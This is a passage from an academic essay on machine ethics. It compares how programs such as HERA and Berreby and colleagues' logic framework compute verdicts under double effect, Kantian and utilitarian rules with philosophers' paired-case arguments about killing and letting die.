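The verdict is overdetermined, because either death would be enough to forbid pulling the lever. Pulling it would be permissible only if each death were either not bad or not caused by the pull. This gives four necessary reasons, each of which uses "or" to join one fact about person 1's death to one about person 2's, such as "person 1's death is bad or pulling the lever causes person 2's death". None of these is part of a sufficient reason, since each sufficient reason mentions only one of the deaths. There is therefore no necessary part of a sufficient reason for the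 program to cite, and Lindner and Möllney conclude that software that puts explanations into words must be ready to use the other two types of reason.

In a one-at-a-time test, this case would produce a row of dashes, because sparing either person alone doesn't change the verdict when the other still dies. Yet whether they live clearly matters under the do-no-harm principle. The footbridge case produces dashes for the same reason, as do all 11 cases with two or more features present in the four-feature example.

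Harder and colleagues describe a measure that distinguishes such a dash from real indifference. It counts the fewest other features that would have to change, without changing the verdict, before the feature became decisive. If that number is n, the feature scores 1/(n + 1), and if no such changes would make it decisive, it scores 0. This score is called "responsibility", though it has nothing to do with blame.

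In the footbridge case, the bad label and the means feature each become decisive only once the modeller removes the other, so each scores 1/2. Intended harm and poor balance score 0 because they are absent, and adding them would never make the push permissible. A simple record of flips would show a dash for all four features, but a map with these scores can show which two make the push impermissible.

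### Too many reasons

The program's explanations can be long. Möllney tests it on a case in which terrorists are flying a hijacked plane with 100 passengers towards a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot the plane down over a desert, and the passengers will die either way. Double effect permits shooting, and the program gives two sufficient and twelve necessary reasons for this verdict. One is that the passengers' deaths do not cause the building to survive, and another is that they do not cause the 500 people to survive. Möllney finds the second much more intuitive, but the program does not rank its reasons, so a user might see only the one about the building.

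The program applies the double effect formula mechanically to refraining and returns "forbidden". Lindner and colleagues avoided this result by calling the principle not applicable. The program gives nine sufficient reasons, which are all correct but amount to two objections. Eight come from the requirement that the agent intend something good. For each of the case's three outcomes, the program can cite either that the government does not intend it or that it is not good, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. The ninth is that the consequences do not add up to more than zero.

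Möllney's solution is to treat certain parts of the formula as single units before the program looks for reasons. If "causes the death, and the death is bad" is one unit, the program no longer splits it into two facts that make little sense separately. In the ordinary trolley case, the program then finds one reason, both necessary and sufficient, why the do-no-harm module forbids the throw. The new method produces odd statements of its own, such as that a death does not cause itself. Somebody must also decide which facts belong together, which is much the same decision as choosing the features for a grid.

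The method can also be slow. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining a do-no-harm verdict on refraining is very quick, but explaining a double-effect verdict takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even with one person on each track. Their program lists every prime implicant, and the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. They expected better algorithms to help. With only a few features, though, running the module on the whole grid is probably easier.

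### The boat, recalculated

Without such a program, people have to explain verdicts themselves, and they can pick the wrong fact. This seems to have happened with the boat. Lindner and colleagues model it with three equations:

- c1 := not a1 (the boat sinks unless the crew throws the biggest passenger overboard)
- c2 := a1 or c1 (he dies if the crew throws him overboard or the boat sinks)
- c3 := c1 (the other three die if the boat sinks)

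Each life again counts as one point, and the sinking itself has no value.

They explain the double effect verdict by saying that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, since he would drown anyway.

The modeller can test this explanation with the variant in which he would survive the sinking, by replacing `c2 := a1 or c1` with `c2 := a1`. The table compares the two versions. Lindner and colleagues published the utilitarian, Pareto and double effect verdicts for the original boat, and everything else in the table is calculated from the HERA definitions.

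| | He would drown anyway (c2 := a1 or c1) | He would survive the sinking (c2 := a1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the throw a but-for cause of his death? | no | yes |
| Is his death a but-for cause of the rescue? | no | no |
| Total of the throw's direct consequences | 3 | 2 |
| Double effect: throw | permissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm: throw | permissible | forbidden |
| Pareto: leave everyone aboard | forbidden | permissible |
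| Utilitarian: throw | permissible (2 against −4) | permissible (2 against −2) |

The double effect verdict stays the same because the rescue doesn't depend on c2. If the program forces c2 to be false but keeps the throw, the boat still floats, as it would in the story if a passing ship picked the man up. The throw also meets the other four conditions because the action and its label are unchanged, the crew still intends only the rescue, and the total is still positive.

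The program for extracting reasons would probably have avoided the mistake. Möllney lists twelve necessary reasons for the hijacked plane case, which has a similar structure. One is that the passengers' deaths do not cause the rescue, but none is about whether shooting down the plane causes those deaths.

The fact that Lindner and colleagues cite has a small role. The man's death enters the sum of direct consequences only if the throw causes it. With three other passengers, counting his death lowers the total from 3 to 2, which does not change the verdict. With only one other passenger, the total would fall from 1 to 0 and the module would forbid the throw. The backup cause's influence on the double effect verdict therefore depends on the number of people saved. It is 1/2 in a grid that compares three other passengers with one, but 0 in a grid that compares three with two.

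Whatever the numbers, the do-no-harm verdict depends on the backup cause and on how the modeller writes it. Möllney's plane passengers are doomed, like the man on the original boat, but in her equation they die if the government shoots or refrains. This equation breaks HERA's convention and makes the do-no-harm module forbid both actions. If she had written, as in the boat model, that they die if the government shoots or the plane hits the building, the module would permit both.

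## Paired cases in moral philosophy and what they assume

Lindner and colleagues' explanation of the boat verdict failed when a single fact changed and the rest stayed the same. Moral philosophers used this kind of test decades before anyone wrote a theory module, relying on their own judgments rather than a program's verdicts. They describe a minimal pair and ask whether one case is morally worse than the other. Kagan called this reasoning a contrast argument.

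### Two men and a bath

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) used a contrast argument against a doctrine that most doctors seemed to accept. The American Medical Association had declared in 1973 that mercy killing was contrary to what the profession stood for, but that patients and families could decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels thought many people accepted this distinction because they believed killing is worse than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases "exactly alike" except that one involved killing and the other letting die. Otherwise, nobody could be confident that this difference explained why one case seemed worse than the other.

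In Rachels's first case, Smith will gain a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second case, Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. He is ready to push the boy's head back under, but he doesn't need to.

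Rachels judged that Jones behaved no better than Smith. He argued that if letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's defence that he had only stood there would have some merit, but it has none. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

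James Rachels also explained why people believe that killing is in itself worse than letting die. Most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the people they hear about letting someone die are doctors with humane motives. The everyday cases they compare are therefore confounded, because the motive changes along with the act.

Perrett defended the same inference in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996). Strictly, the bath cases differ in more than one respect, since Jones's cousin has a real accident, while Smith fakes one. Most readers have thought these differences don't affect the argument, though the accident became important in a later dispute.

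### Pairs that seem to show a difference

Philosophers also use pairs to argue that a distinction does matter. In the 1967 article that introduced the trolley problem, Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards five people or towards one, with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent person executed. Each can cause one person to die instead of five, but Foot thought only the driver may do so. She reasoned that the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, whereas the judge must choose between killing one person and failing to save five. In her view, the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn later developed this idea into an account of why rights against harm take priority over rights to aid.

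Thomson tested Foot's explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone. Yet most people think he may throw it. Thomson compared the bystander with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy person for his organs, and most people think the surgeon may not do this. Both would kill one person to avoid letting five die, so the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why only the surgeon would be acting wrongly.

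Thomson also invented the curved sidetrack, which philosophers call the loop. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, reports that she thought diverting the trolley was permissible there too. Norcross agrees, but Henry Richardson thinks it is wrong because the one person's death is then a means of saving the five. The extra track changes HERA's double effect verdict, but philosophers disagree about whether it changes what the bystander may do.

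When a pair of cases seems to show that one feature makes a difference, another feature may explain the difference instead. The surgeon, for example, has patients who trust him, and the public would avoid hospitals if surgeons behaved like this. Norcross removes these institutional details as far as he can when he presents the case to students.

### Kamm's series of cases

Frances Kamm's solution is to use many more cases and match them more closely. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she tells readers to consider as many of their own judgments about cases as they need. If a judgment conflicts with a simple principle, they should look for a different principle that fits all their judgments instead of dismissing the judgment. She thinks one person who analyses her own judgments carefully will achieve more than a survey of everyone's.

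Her principle depends on fine causal details. In the ordinary switch case, she says, turning the trolley away is the same event as the five becoming safe, not a cause of it. In the surgeon's case, removing the organs kills one person and causes the rescue of the others, which is much harder to justify.

The loop case seems similar to the surgeon case, because turning the trolley saves the five only if it hits someone. Kamm replies that turning it removes the original threat, a trolley approaching from one direction, and that the trolley coming round the loop is a new threat, which arises only because someone removed the first. She contrasts this with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five from the start. If we divert the trolley, it will gently push a person into the tractor's path, and the tractor will stop when it kills him. Kamm thinks diverting the trolley is wrong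 here, because his death removes a threat that the five already faced.

Norcross doubts that a trolley coming from another direction is a new threat, and tests this with another case. A trolley is heading for five people, and further up the track a large person is about to cross. The trolley will miss him unless we speed it up, in which case it will hit him and stop. By Kamm's reasoning, speeding up the trolley frees the five from being hit at one speed and creates the new problem of being hit at another, so it should be as acceptable as diverting the trolley in the loop. Norcross expects most opponents of consequentialism to reject this. His objection resembles the closeness problem, since in both, redescribing the same events can change what a principle permits.

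### What one pair can prove

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) challenged the step from a single pair of cases to a general conclusion. Even if Rachels is right that Smith and Jones are equally bad, his conclusion about killing in general also assumes that a morally relevant feature must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Without this assumption, the difference between killing and letting die might matter in a hospital even if it doesn't matter in Rachels's bathroom case.

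Kagan thought that this assumption depended on another, which he called the additive assumption. It states that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its features. In symbols:

status = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Suppose each feature of a case adds a positive or negative amount to a total, and one of those features is whether the agent kills or lets die. Changing killing to letting die then changes only the amount that feature adds, so the total changes by the same amount in every pair of cases. If the total stays the same in one pair, the change must be zero in every pair.

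The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of his objections to the additive assumption. The first is that someone could describe an equally well-matched pair of cases in which killing does seem far worse than letting die. If one pair is enough to show whether killing is worse, the two pairs together prove that it is and that it isn't. If one pair is not enough, Rachels's argument fails too.

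His second objection is that we have no special reason to think features combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function. Self-defence is a common example. Suppose that killing counts as −10 and letting die as −4, and that we multiply by 1 in ordinary cases and by 0 when the person who dies is a murderous attacker. Killing the attacker and letting him die then both come to 0, but killing an innocent person is still worse than letting one die. Someone who looked only at the attacker's case would wrongly conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters.

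Selfish malice might have a similar effect in Rachels's bathtub cases. If it already makes each man's conduct as bad as it could be, the difference between killing and letting die may not make one man's conduct worse than the other's, even if it matters in other cases. Rachels could reply that this is only a possibility and that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

Norcross defends Rachels in much this way. Any two matched cases share features that could have been different, and a critic can always say that one of these explains the result. Smith and Jones both act in bathrooms, but it would be silly to conclude that the argument applies only there. A critic who thinks killing is worse when the motive is kind must explain why kindness would make the distinction matter. Without such an explanation, Norcross says, the burden of proof is on those who think killing is worse.

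This is a fair answer to someone who only points out that motives in hospitals differ. It is less effective against Kagan's first objection, because a critic with an opposing pair of cases has some evidence that the distinction matters, even if the critic can't explain why it matters only sometimes.

Kamm agrees with Kagan that a feature's moral effect can vary with context, but she thinks killing is worse in itself. She argues from properties that letting die always has and killing may lack. Someone who dies because another person fails to help loses only a life that he would have had with that help. Some killings share this property, for example when the killer has been keeping the victim alive. If sharing it makes a killing less bad, and no essential property of killing would make a letting die less bad, Kamm takes this as evidence that the two differ morally.

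Norcross replies that the property would then matter, rather than the difference between killing and letting die. He compares this to his grandfather's view that a pint of Guinness a day is better than any other amount. That view doesn't make "a pint" better than "a glass", because a glass may hold a pint and only the amount of beer matters.

### Can moral reasons be added up?

The additive assumption has led to a wider debate about whether values and reasons can be summed. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses the claim that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Some familiar cases seem to be exceptions, such as a football team of mediocre players who work well together and beat a team of brilliant individuals. Brown argues that additivity is significant only when both the parts and the wholes can exist independently, as material objects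 can, and so is not significant for propositions. He gives redness as an example of something incomplete, since nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.

His point may apply to Rachels's question. Every killing has a motive, a victim and a method, just as every red thing is a particular shade of red. If his point applies, it is unclear what it would mean to measure the badness of killing by itself, although we can still ask which of two complete acts is worse.

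Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, examines a precise version of the additive model. Each relevant feature xᵢ has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a weight wᵢ. One ought to act, in the sense of being permitted to, if the sum of wᵢxᵢ passes a threshold of zero. The model can use a strict threshold, which requires the sum to be greater than zero, or a weak one, which requires it to be at least zero. With two features, the sums are as follows:

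| Features present | Sum |
|---|---|
| Both | w₁ + w₂ |
| Only the first | w₁ − w₂ |
| Only the second | w₂ − w₁ |
| Neither | −w₁ − w₂ |

Keeling argues that there are "conjunctive" cases, in which one ought to act only if both features are present, and "disjunctive" cases, in which either is enough. The model can't handle both because the two middle sums in the table are the same number with opposite signs, so they can be on the same side of the threshold only if both are zero. A sum of zero fails the strict threshold and passes the weak one, so the model gets the disjunctive cases wrong if it uses the strict threshold and the conjunctive cases wrong if it uses the weak one.

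The principle of double effect makes the difficulty worse, because it requires an action to meet all of its conditions and has more than two. Let xᵢ be 1 when an action meets condition i and −1 when it doesn't, let wᵢ be the weight on that condition, and let S be the weighted sum when the action meets them all. Failing only condition i lowers the sum to S − 2wᵢ. With n conditions, these n lower sums add up to (n − 2)S. If n is three or more and S passes the threshold, at least one of the lower sums also passes. Therefore, no choice of weights makes Keeling's model permit actions that break no conditions and forbid every action that breaks exactly one. This calculation is not in Keeling's paper.

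The result depends on counting each condition an action meets in its favour. If meeting a condition scores 0 and breaking one scores −1, the sum is zero when the action meets every condition and negative otherwise. The weak threshold then gives exactly the double effect verdicts. Keeling considers a version of the model in which absent features have no force, and finds a similar dilemma. Adding up violations still works for this one principle, though, and it helps to explain how a module can use a feature that does not show in its verdicts.

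### Do the bath cases mislead?

Kagan's first objection requires a pair in which killing seems worse than letting die, and Scott Hill proposed one in 2018. He kept Rachels's second case, in which Jones finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. In Hill's new case, the boy has the same accident and Jones has the same motive, but Jones insists on killing him instead of letting him die. Many people feel that the killing is worse.

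Zak Kopeikin thought Hill's cases misled people, partly because only one of the two men prefers to kill. In his version, the men are equally indifferent. Smith and Jones each find the boy drowning and toss a coin to decide what to do. Smith's coin lands heads, so he gently holds the unconscious boy under, while Jones's lands tails, so he watches. Kopeikin judged the two acts equally bad.

Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, shares this judgment but doesn't trust it. He appeals to moral luck, the idea that how we judge someone can depend on things outside their control. In Thomas Nagel's example, two drunk drivers mount the same kerb in the same way, but one kills a family who happen to be there. Most people first think this driver did something worse. When someone points out that only luck separates the two, the moral difference seems to shrink or disappear.

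Hill concludes that emphasising luck makes different acts seem alike. The coin toss emphasises luck as much as possible, so people would judge the two men equally bad even if killing were worse. Kopeikin replies that there is moral luck in the coin cases only if killing is already worse than letting die. Hill accepts this but says it supports his objection, because the two acts would seem equally bad whether or not they were. The coin cases therefore can't test whether killing is worse than letting die.

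This would be a serious defect in the test, but Hill's evidence for it is indirect. The drivers' acts have different outcomes, and luck makes that difference seem less important, whereas in the coin cases the boy dies either way. Hill replies that luck hides moral differences of every kind, but the driver cases alone do not establish this. He also says the driver cases should persuade utilitarians, who think the driver who killed a family did something worse because of the consequences.

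Kopeikin also worried that the killing in Hill's example is more violent than the letting die. Hill responded with a version in which Jones plans to kill the boy with a gentle gas and discovers that a separate leak will kill him anyway. In one case Jones lets the leak kill the boy, and in the other he repairs the leak and releases his own gas. The death is equally gentle in both cases, and Hill still finds the killing at least slightly worse.

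A critic might say that the Jones who repairs the leak is worse only because he is so keen to kill the boy himself. Hill asks why this keenness would make him worse if killing were no worse than letting die. Insisting on wearing a green shirt while committing murder doesn't make the murder worse. The critic could reply that wanting to kill personally suggests pleasure in having power over the victim, which, unlike a liking for green, would be a bad motive even if killing and letting die were equally wrong.

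Another of Hill's pairs is less closely matched. In one case, someone spends $3,400 over four years on things such as video games, dental work and books for their children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the other, someone receives the same things in exchange for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks only the second is wrong. But the first person spends their own money, while the second accepts payment for a death, so the cases differ in more than whether the person kills or lets die.

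Hill acknowledges that if the killer's character is always worse, there may be no pairs that differ only in killing and letting die. He suggests two looser definitions of such a pair. The first requires only that the cases be as similar as they can be when one is a killing and the other a letting die. The second allows further differences if they result from the difference between killing and letting die. Under the second definition, a modeller who edits one entry could ignore other facts that change only as a result of the edit. This definition is harder to apply to Hill's own pair, because Jones's preference for killing the boy explains the killing and is not obviously a result of it.

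### Judgments that change with the order of the cases

Norcross raises a more general doubt about whether people's judgments are stable enough for this work. He tested a trolley case that Peter Unger devised. A trolley is heading for six people, and there are four options:

1. Do nothing, and the six die.
2. Divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills three.
3. Send a second trolley into its path, which kills the two passengers in the second trolley.
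4. Use a remote control to send a large man on motorised roller skates into its path, which kills him.

In several classes, Norcross gave half of his students all four options. Between 75 and 85 per cent of them said using the man was at least permissible. The other half saw only the first and last options, and in all but one class between 65 and 75 per cent of them said doing nothing was the only permissible choice. In the remaining class, a slight majority said using the man was permissible. All the students said the two middle options made no moral difference.

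The order of the cases also affected students' answers. When Norcross described the ordinary switch case before the surgeon case, more than 95 per cent of students said diverting the trolley was permissible, and about 85 per cent then said the transplants were impermissible. When he put the surgeon case first, more students rejected the transplants, and a much smaller majority accepted diverting the trolley.

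These were classroom exercises, and Norcross reports only rough percentages. The results still matter for contrast arguments, because anyone who compares two cases must consider one first. A philosopher who judges the cases alone, as Kamm recommends, would not notice if the order affected the answer.

Norcross also finds that few people share some of Kamm's judgments. Suppose a bystander has diverted a trolley from five people towards three, and can now divert it again towards one person, whom a single diversion could not have reached. Kamm thinks the second diversion is wrong. Everyone Norcross has described the case to disagrees, including many opponents of consequentialism. He adds that if someone tied the two levers together with string, a single pull would send the trolley to the one person, and it is hard to believe that the string makes the difference between right and wrong.

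Kamm could reply that most people have not thought about such cases as carefully as she has. But practice can also train a philosopher to see differences that her theory needs. Norcross's own criticisms rely on judgments about cases too, such as the judgment about the string, so his evidence can't justify ignoring all such judgments.

### Applying the same inference to a program

The double effect module can test Rachels's inference because anyone can read the rule and see whether a feature matters to it. The table gives HERA's calculated verdicts on throwing the switch and the number of conditions that doing so breaks.

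| Track | Neutral act label | Bad act label |
|---|---|---|
| Straight: the death is a side effect | permissible (0 broken) | forbidden (1 broken) |
| Curved: the death is a means | forbidden (1 broken) | forbidden (2 broken) |

The verdicts in the right-hand column form a null pair, in which changing the causal role changes nothing. The module does forbid bad means, but its verdict on the curved track with a bad label is overdetermined. Rachels's reasoning would therefore lead to the false conclusion that whether a death is a means makes no difference to the module's verdicts. A null pair doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, even when the cases match perfectly and nobody is mistaken about either verdict.

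The comparison is not entirely fair to Rachels. He asked whether either Smith or Jones behaved better, not whether each did something forbidden, which both obviously did. His question is closer to comparing the numbers in brackets, which count broken conditions. On the curved track, the throw with a bad label breaks two conditions instead of one, so the count does change with the causal role. It changes in both columns because it is a simple sum. Rachels's inference would work for this count, as Kagan's analysis predicts, though it fails for the verdict.

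Philosophers, who can't look up the rule in this way, start with judgments about Smith and Jones, or about the bystander and the surgeon, and try to work out which principle would justify them. A judgment can count against a principle because the person who makes it has not simply calculated it from that principle. With a module, somebody has already written down the principle, and the program derives the verdicts from it.

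HERA's do-no-harm module would forbid Smith from drowning his cousin and permit Jones to do nothing. The utilitarian module would forbid both, if the case model leaves out the inheritance. Both results are calculated from the modules' definitions. Neither is evidence for or against Rachels, because the do-no-harm module treats the men differently only because HERA's designers decided that refraining causes nothing, and the utilitarian module treats them alike because it evaluates only outcomes.

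Computed verdicts are more stable than the students' answers. The order of the cases does not affect the verdicts of HERA's modules. Adding Unger's two middle options would not change any of the five modules' verdicts on using the large man, provided the modeller keeps his entries the same. This too follows from the definitions. But a module that applies a mistaken principle will be just as consistent, so stability doesn't make a module's verdicts better evidence about what matters morally.

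A program can still help with the philosophers' task by working out what a principle implies, so that people can decide whether to accept it. In one of Norcross's cases, for example, a missile can stop a meteor that will kill many people, but somebody must press the launch button. An accident has killed one of the two scientists in the launch room and left the other, Homer, unconscious. General Moe, who is outside, can throw in a grenade. The explosion will push the dead man's body onto the button, but it will also kill Homer. His death is a side effect, because the body would press the button whether or not he survived.

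Norcross then adds a safety device that blocks the launch while it detects anyone alive in the room. Now Homer's death is a means of saving the many. The two versions can be modeled with the same equations as the straight and curved tracks, so HERA's double effect module would permit throwing the grenade without the device and forbid it with the device. Norcross finds it absurd that the way a trigger works could make this difference. A defender of double effect may accept the result or object that Moe did not know about the device and so did not intend to use Homer's death. The program can establish only that the formula has this implication, so any evidence against the principle comes from the judgment that the implication is wrong.

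## What a feature map says about a theory that has been formalized crudely

A program can work out what a principle implies only if its formula expresses that principle. Most formulas are much cruder than the theories they are named after, so a feature map may describe the formula but reveal little about the theory. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) is a good test case because it prints short rules for eight theories together with the verdicts, so a reader can change the case and work out the new result by hand. Unless otherwise noted, the verdicts on altered cases below come from applying published rules this way and do not appear in the original papers.

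### Three treatments and eight theories

In their example, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a disease that is hard to live with.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Gamma has a complication. Thirty of the 50 patients it cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

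The program works out what each treatment causes, scores the results as good or bad, and then applies the eight theories:

- **Purely bad actions:** forbids a treatment that has bad consequences and no good ones.
- **Least bad consequence:** forbids a treatment if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another treatment.
- **Benefits against costs:** forbids a treatment if its total score is negative.
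- **Act utilitarianism:** forbids a treatment if another one has a higher total.
- **Rule utilitarianism:** adds up the totals of all the actions that fall under the same moral rule, and forbids them all if the sum is negative.
- **Code of conduct:** forbids any treatment that kills.
- **Kantian principle:** forbids a treatment if it causes an event that involves people and is not one of the doctor's aims.
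- **Double effect:** forbids a treatment if the act itself is bad, if a bad event leads to a good one, or if the total is negative.

Berreby and colleagues ran the program with two accounts of what is good. The first is based on the value of helpfulness, so a cure counts as +1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as 0. The second is based on the right to life. The table lists the treatments that each theory permits.

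| Theory | Good defined by helpfulness | Good defined by the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Purely bad actions | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | none | none |
| Kantian principle | none | none |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

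### Why act utilitarianism changes its choice

Act utilitarianism chooses Gamma under the first account and Alpha under the second, although the treatments and their results stay the same. The verdict changes because the rule for rights treats an event that involves people as bad if it violates the right and good if it does not. Leaving a patient ill does not violate the right to life, so it counts as +1, the same as a cure.

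The totals under the right to life are therefore:

- Alpha: 15 + 65 − 20 = 60
- Beta: 30 + 45 − 25 = 50
- Gamma: 50 + 20 − 30 = 40

Everyone who survives adds a point and everyone who dies subtracts one. In a group of 100 with d deaths, the total is 100 − 2d, so the module picks the treatment with the fewest deaths, regardless of the number of cures.

This choice is defensible. The second account comes from what Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is a world without rights violations. Someone who held that view might well prefer the treatment that kills the fewest people.

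The scoring is harder to defend when a theory uses the total to decide whether a treatment is acceptable at all. Suppose a drug kills 49 patients out of 100 and cures nobody. Its total under the right to life is 51 − 49 = 2, so both the benefits-against-costs rule and double effect permit it. Even the rule against purely bad actions permits it, because leaving 51 people ill counts as a good consequence. If helpfulness defines the good, all three rules forbid the drug. This problem could not appear in the published tables because every treatment in them cures somebody.

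Rule utilitarianism's verdict also depends on how the modeller groups treatments under rules. Under the first account, it permits Alpha, even though Alpha kills more people than it cures, because the modeller placed all three treatments under one rule about giving "uncertain cures" and their totals add up to −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. If each treatment had its own rule, the module would forbid Alpha. Rule utilitarians have to decide how general a moral rule should be, and here the modeller makes that decision in a single line of the case model.

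### The same cures with and without transplants

Under the helpfulness account, double effect permits Beta and forbids Gamma. The transplants may not explain this difference, because Gamma also cures and kills more people than Beta. The two are therefore a confounded pair, like the switch and footbridge cases of Bonnemains and colleagues.

A closer pair keeps Gamma's numbers and changes only how 30 of the patients recover. In the original, those 30 need organs from the patients who die, whereas the drug in the variant cures all 50 directly.

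Double effect's verdict now changes from forbidden to permissible under either account of the good. In the original, the deaths lead to cures, so a bad event brings about a good one. In the variant, the deaths lead to nothing further, and the total is still positive. The other seven theories' verdicts on Gamma don't change.

To build this variant, the modeller must remove the case model's link from the deaths to the extra cures and raise the number of direct cures from 20 to 50. Removing only the link would leave 30 patients with no outcome, because the model would contain only 20 cures, 30 deaths and 20 unchanged patients. The table compares the two ways of removing the transplants under the helpfulness account.

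| Theory | Link removed, 50 cured directly | Link removed, only 20 cured |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits against costs | – | Gamma becomes forbidden |
| Act utilitarianism | – | Beta replaces Gamma as the only permissible treatment |
| Rule utilitarianism | – | all three treatments become forbidden |
| Double effect | Gamma becomes permissible | – |

The careless edit produces almost the opposite map. Double effect appears unaffected by the transplants, but it now forbids Gamma for a different reason, which is that the total has fallen to −10. A third version would follow the story more literally. Berreby and colleagues say the 30 recipients would have died without their transplants, so cancelling the operations would bring the deaths to 60.

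The printed double effect rule also contains a naming error. Its third part refers to a test called "benefitsCosts", but the program defines that test as "benCosts". As printed, the program never finds anything forbidden under "benefitsCosts", so the third part never applies and double effect permits Alpha under the helpfulness account. The published table lists Alpha as forbidden, which suggests that the program that produced it used matching names.

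The slip does not affect the transplant pair, because Gamma's total is positive in both versions. It would matter to anyone who built a full map from the printed rules. Without the third part, no change in the number of cures or deaths could flip the double effect verdict, so the doctrine would appear on the map to ignore proportion.

### Three versions of Kant's principle

The Kantian module forbids Gamma both with and without the transplants. This is surprising, because Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, and only the version with transplants uses the dead patients to cure others.

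The module misses the difference because it forbids any event that involves people and is not an aim. The deaths are such an event in both versions. Leaving 20 patients unchanged is also such an event, so the module would still forbid Gamma if nobody died. It would even forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged.

The rule is also too lenient in some cases. Suppose a treatment cures 70 patients and kills the other 30. The module forbids the treatment if the doctor aims only at the cures, but permits it if he also aims to kill the 30, because every event that involves people is then one of his aims.

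No Kantian would accept this flip, because the rule checks whether an *event* is an end of the action, while Kant's principle is about treating *people* as ends. The mistake does not show in the published results, since the module forbids all three treatments under both accounts of the good. Berreby and colleagues do say their rules are only one of many possible translations of the philosophical principles.

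HERA's Kantian module avoids this mistake because Lindner and Bentzen require the agent's goals to benefit, and not harm, anyone used as a means. An aim to kill the 30 patients would therefore count against the treatment.

We can apply their module to the transplant pair by assuming that the cures are the doctor's goals, the deaths harm those who die, and nothing affects the unchanged patients. Their narrow definition of a means, unlike their broad one, again requires a contribution to the goal.

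| Kantian module | Gamma with transplants | Gamma without transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lindner and Bentzen, narrow definition | forbidden | permissible |
| Lindner and Bentzen, broad definition | forbidden | forbidden |

The transplants change the verdict only under the narrow definition, and even that depends on another entry. In some of their examples, Lindner and Bentzen record that the action itself affects someone. If a modeller did the same here, because taking the drug affects every patient, then everyone who took it would be a means to the cures. The patients who die would still gain nothing, so the narrow definition would forbid Gamma with or without transplants.

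Lindner and Bentzen say they want an interpretation of Kant that is precise enough to be useful in machine ethics, not one that is close to correct. In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a later paper in French, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia try to reproduce what philosophers recommend, which is a more demanding goal. A module that approves of a treatment once the doctor also wants the deaths would not meet that goal. The same verdict would be a less serious failure in a system described only as inspired by Kant, but the rule behind it would still be a poor one to give a medical robot.

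Kant's own examples are a better check on a Kantian module than the trolley problem, because Kant gave his answers to them. Lindner and Bentzen tested their module on several. It forbids borrowing money on a false promise to repay it, since the lender is used and doesn't benefit from the borrower's goal. It permits someone to have a leg amputated to survive, which Kant also permitted, because the person harmed benefits from the goal. Lindner and Bentzen point out that double effect, read strictly, would forbid the amputation as a harmful means.

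The module does less well with Kant's duty to help others. If Bob lets Alice drown, he does not use her for anything, so the module permits him to walk away. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires the agent to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob must rescue Alice.

Lindner and Bentzen found no solution for another of Kant's examples, a man who could become a great artist but would rather enjoy an easy life. Kant thought he had a duty to develop his talent. In the model, both options benefit only the man, and no entry represents what is wrong with laziness. A modeller could force Kant's verdict by inventing people who would enjoy the man's paintings, but they reject this because Kant considered developing one's talent a duty to oneself. A map built from their model would have no row for the feature that matters in this case.

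### Four versions of double effect

Programmers have formalized double effect more often than Kant's principle, so we can check whether the same edits flip the verdicts of different versions. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote an earlier program that applies only this doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a richer logic that can express what an agent knows, believes and intends. With HERA and the 2017 program, there are four versions, which differ in how they represent means, intention and proportion.

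HERA counts a bad event as a means if the good result would not have happened without it. The 2015 program instead follows the chain of events that actually occurred, and counts a bad event as a means if it leads to a good event or prevents another bad one.

Berreby and colleagues avoid the but-for test because it handles backup causes poorly. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to break it with another, their program counts her throw as the cause because it is part of the chain of events that broke the bottle.

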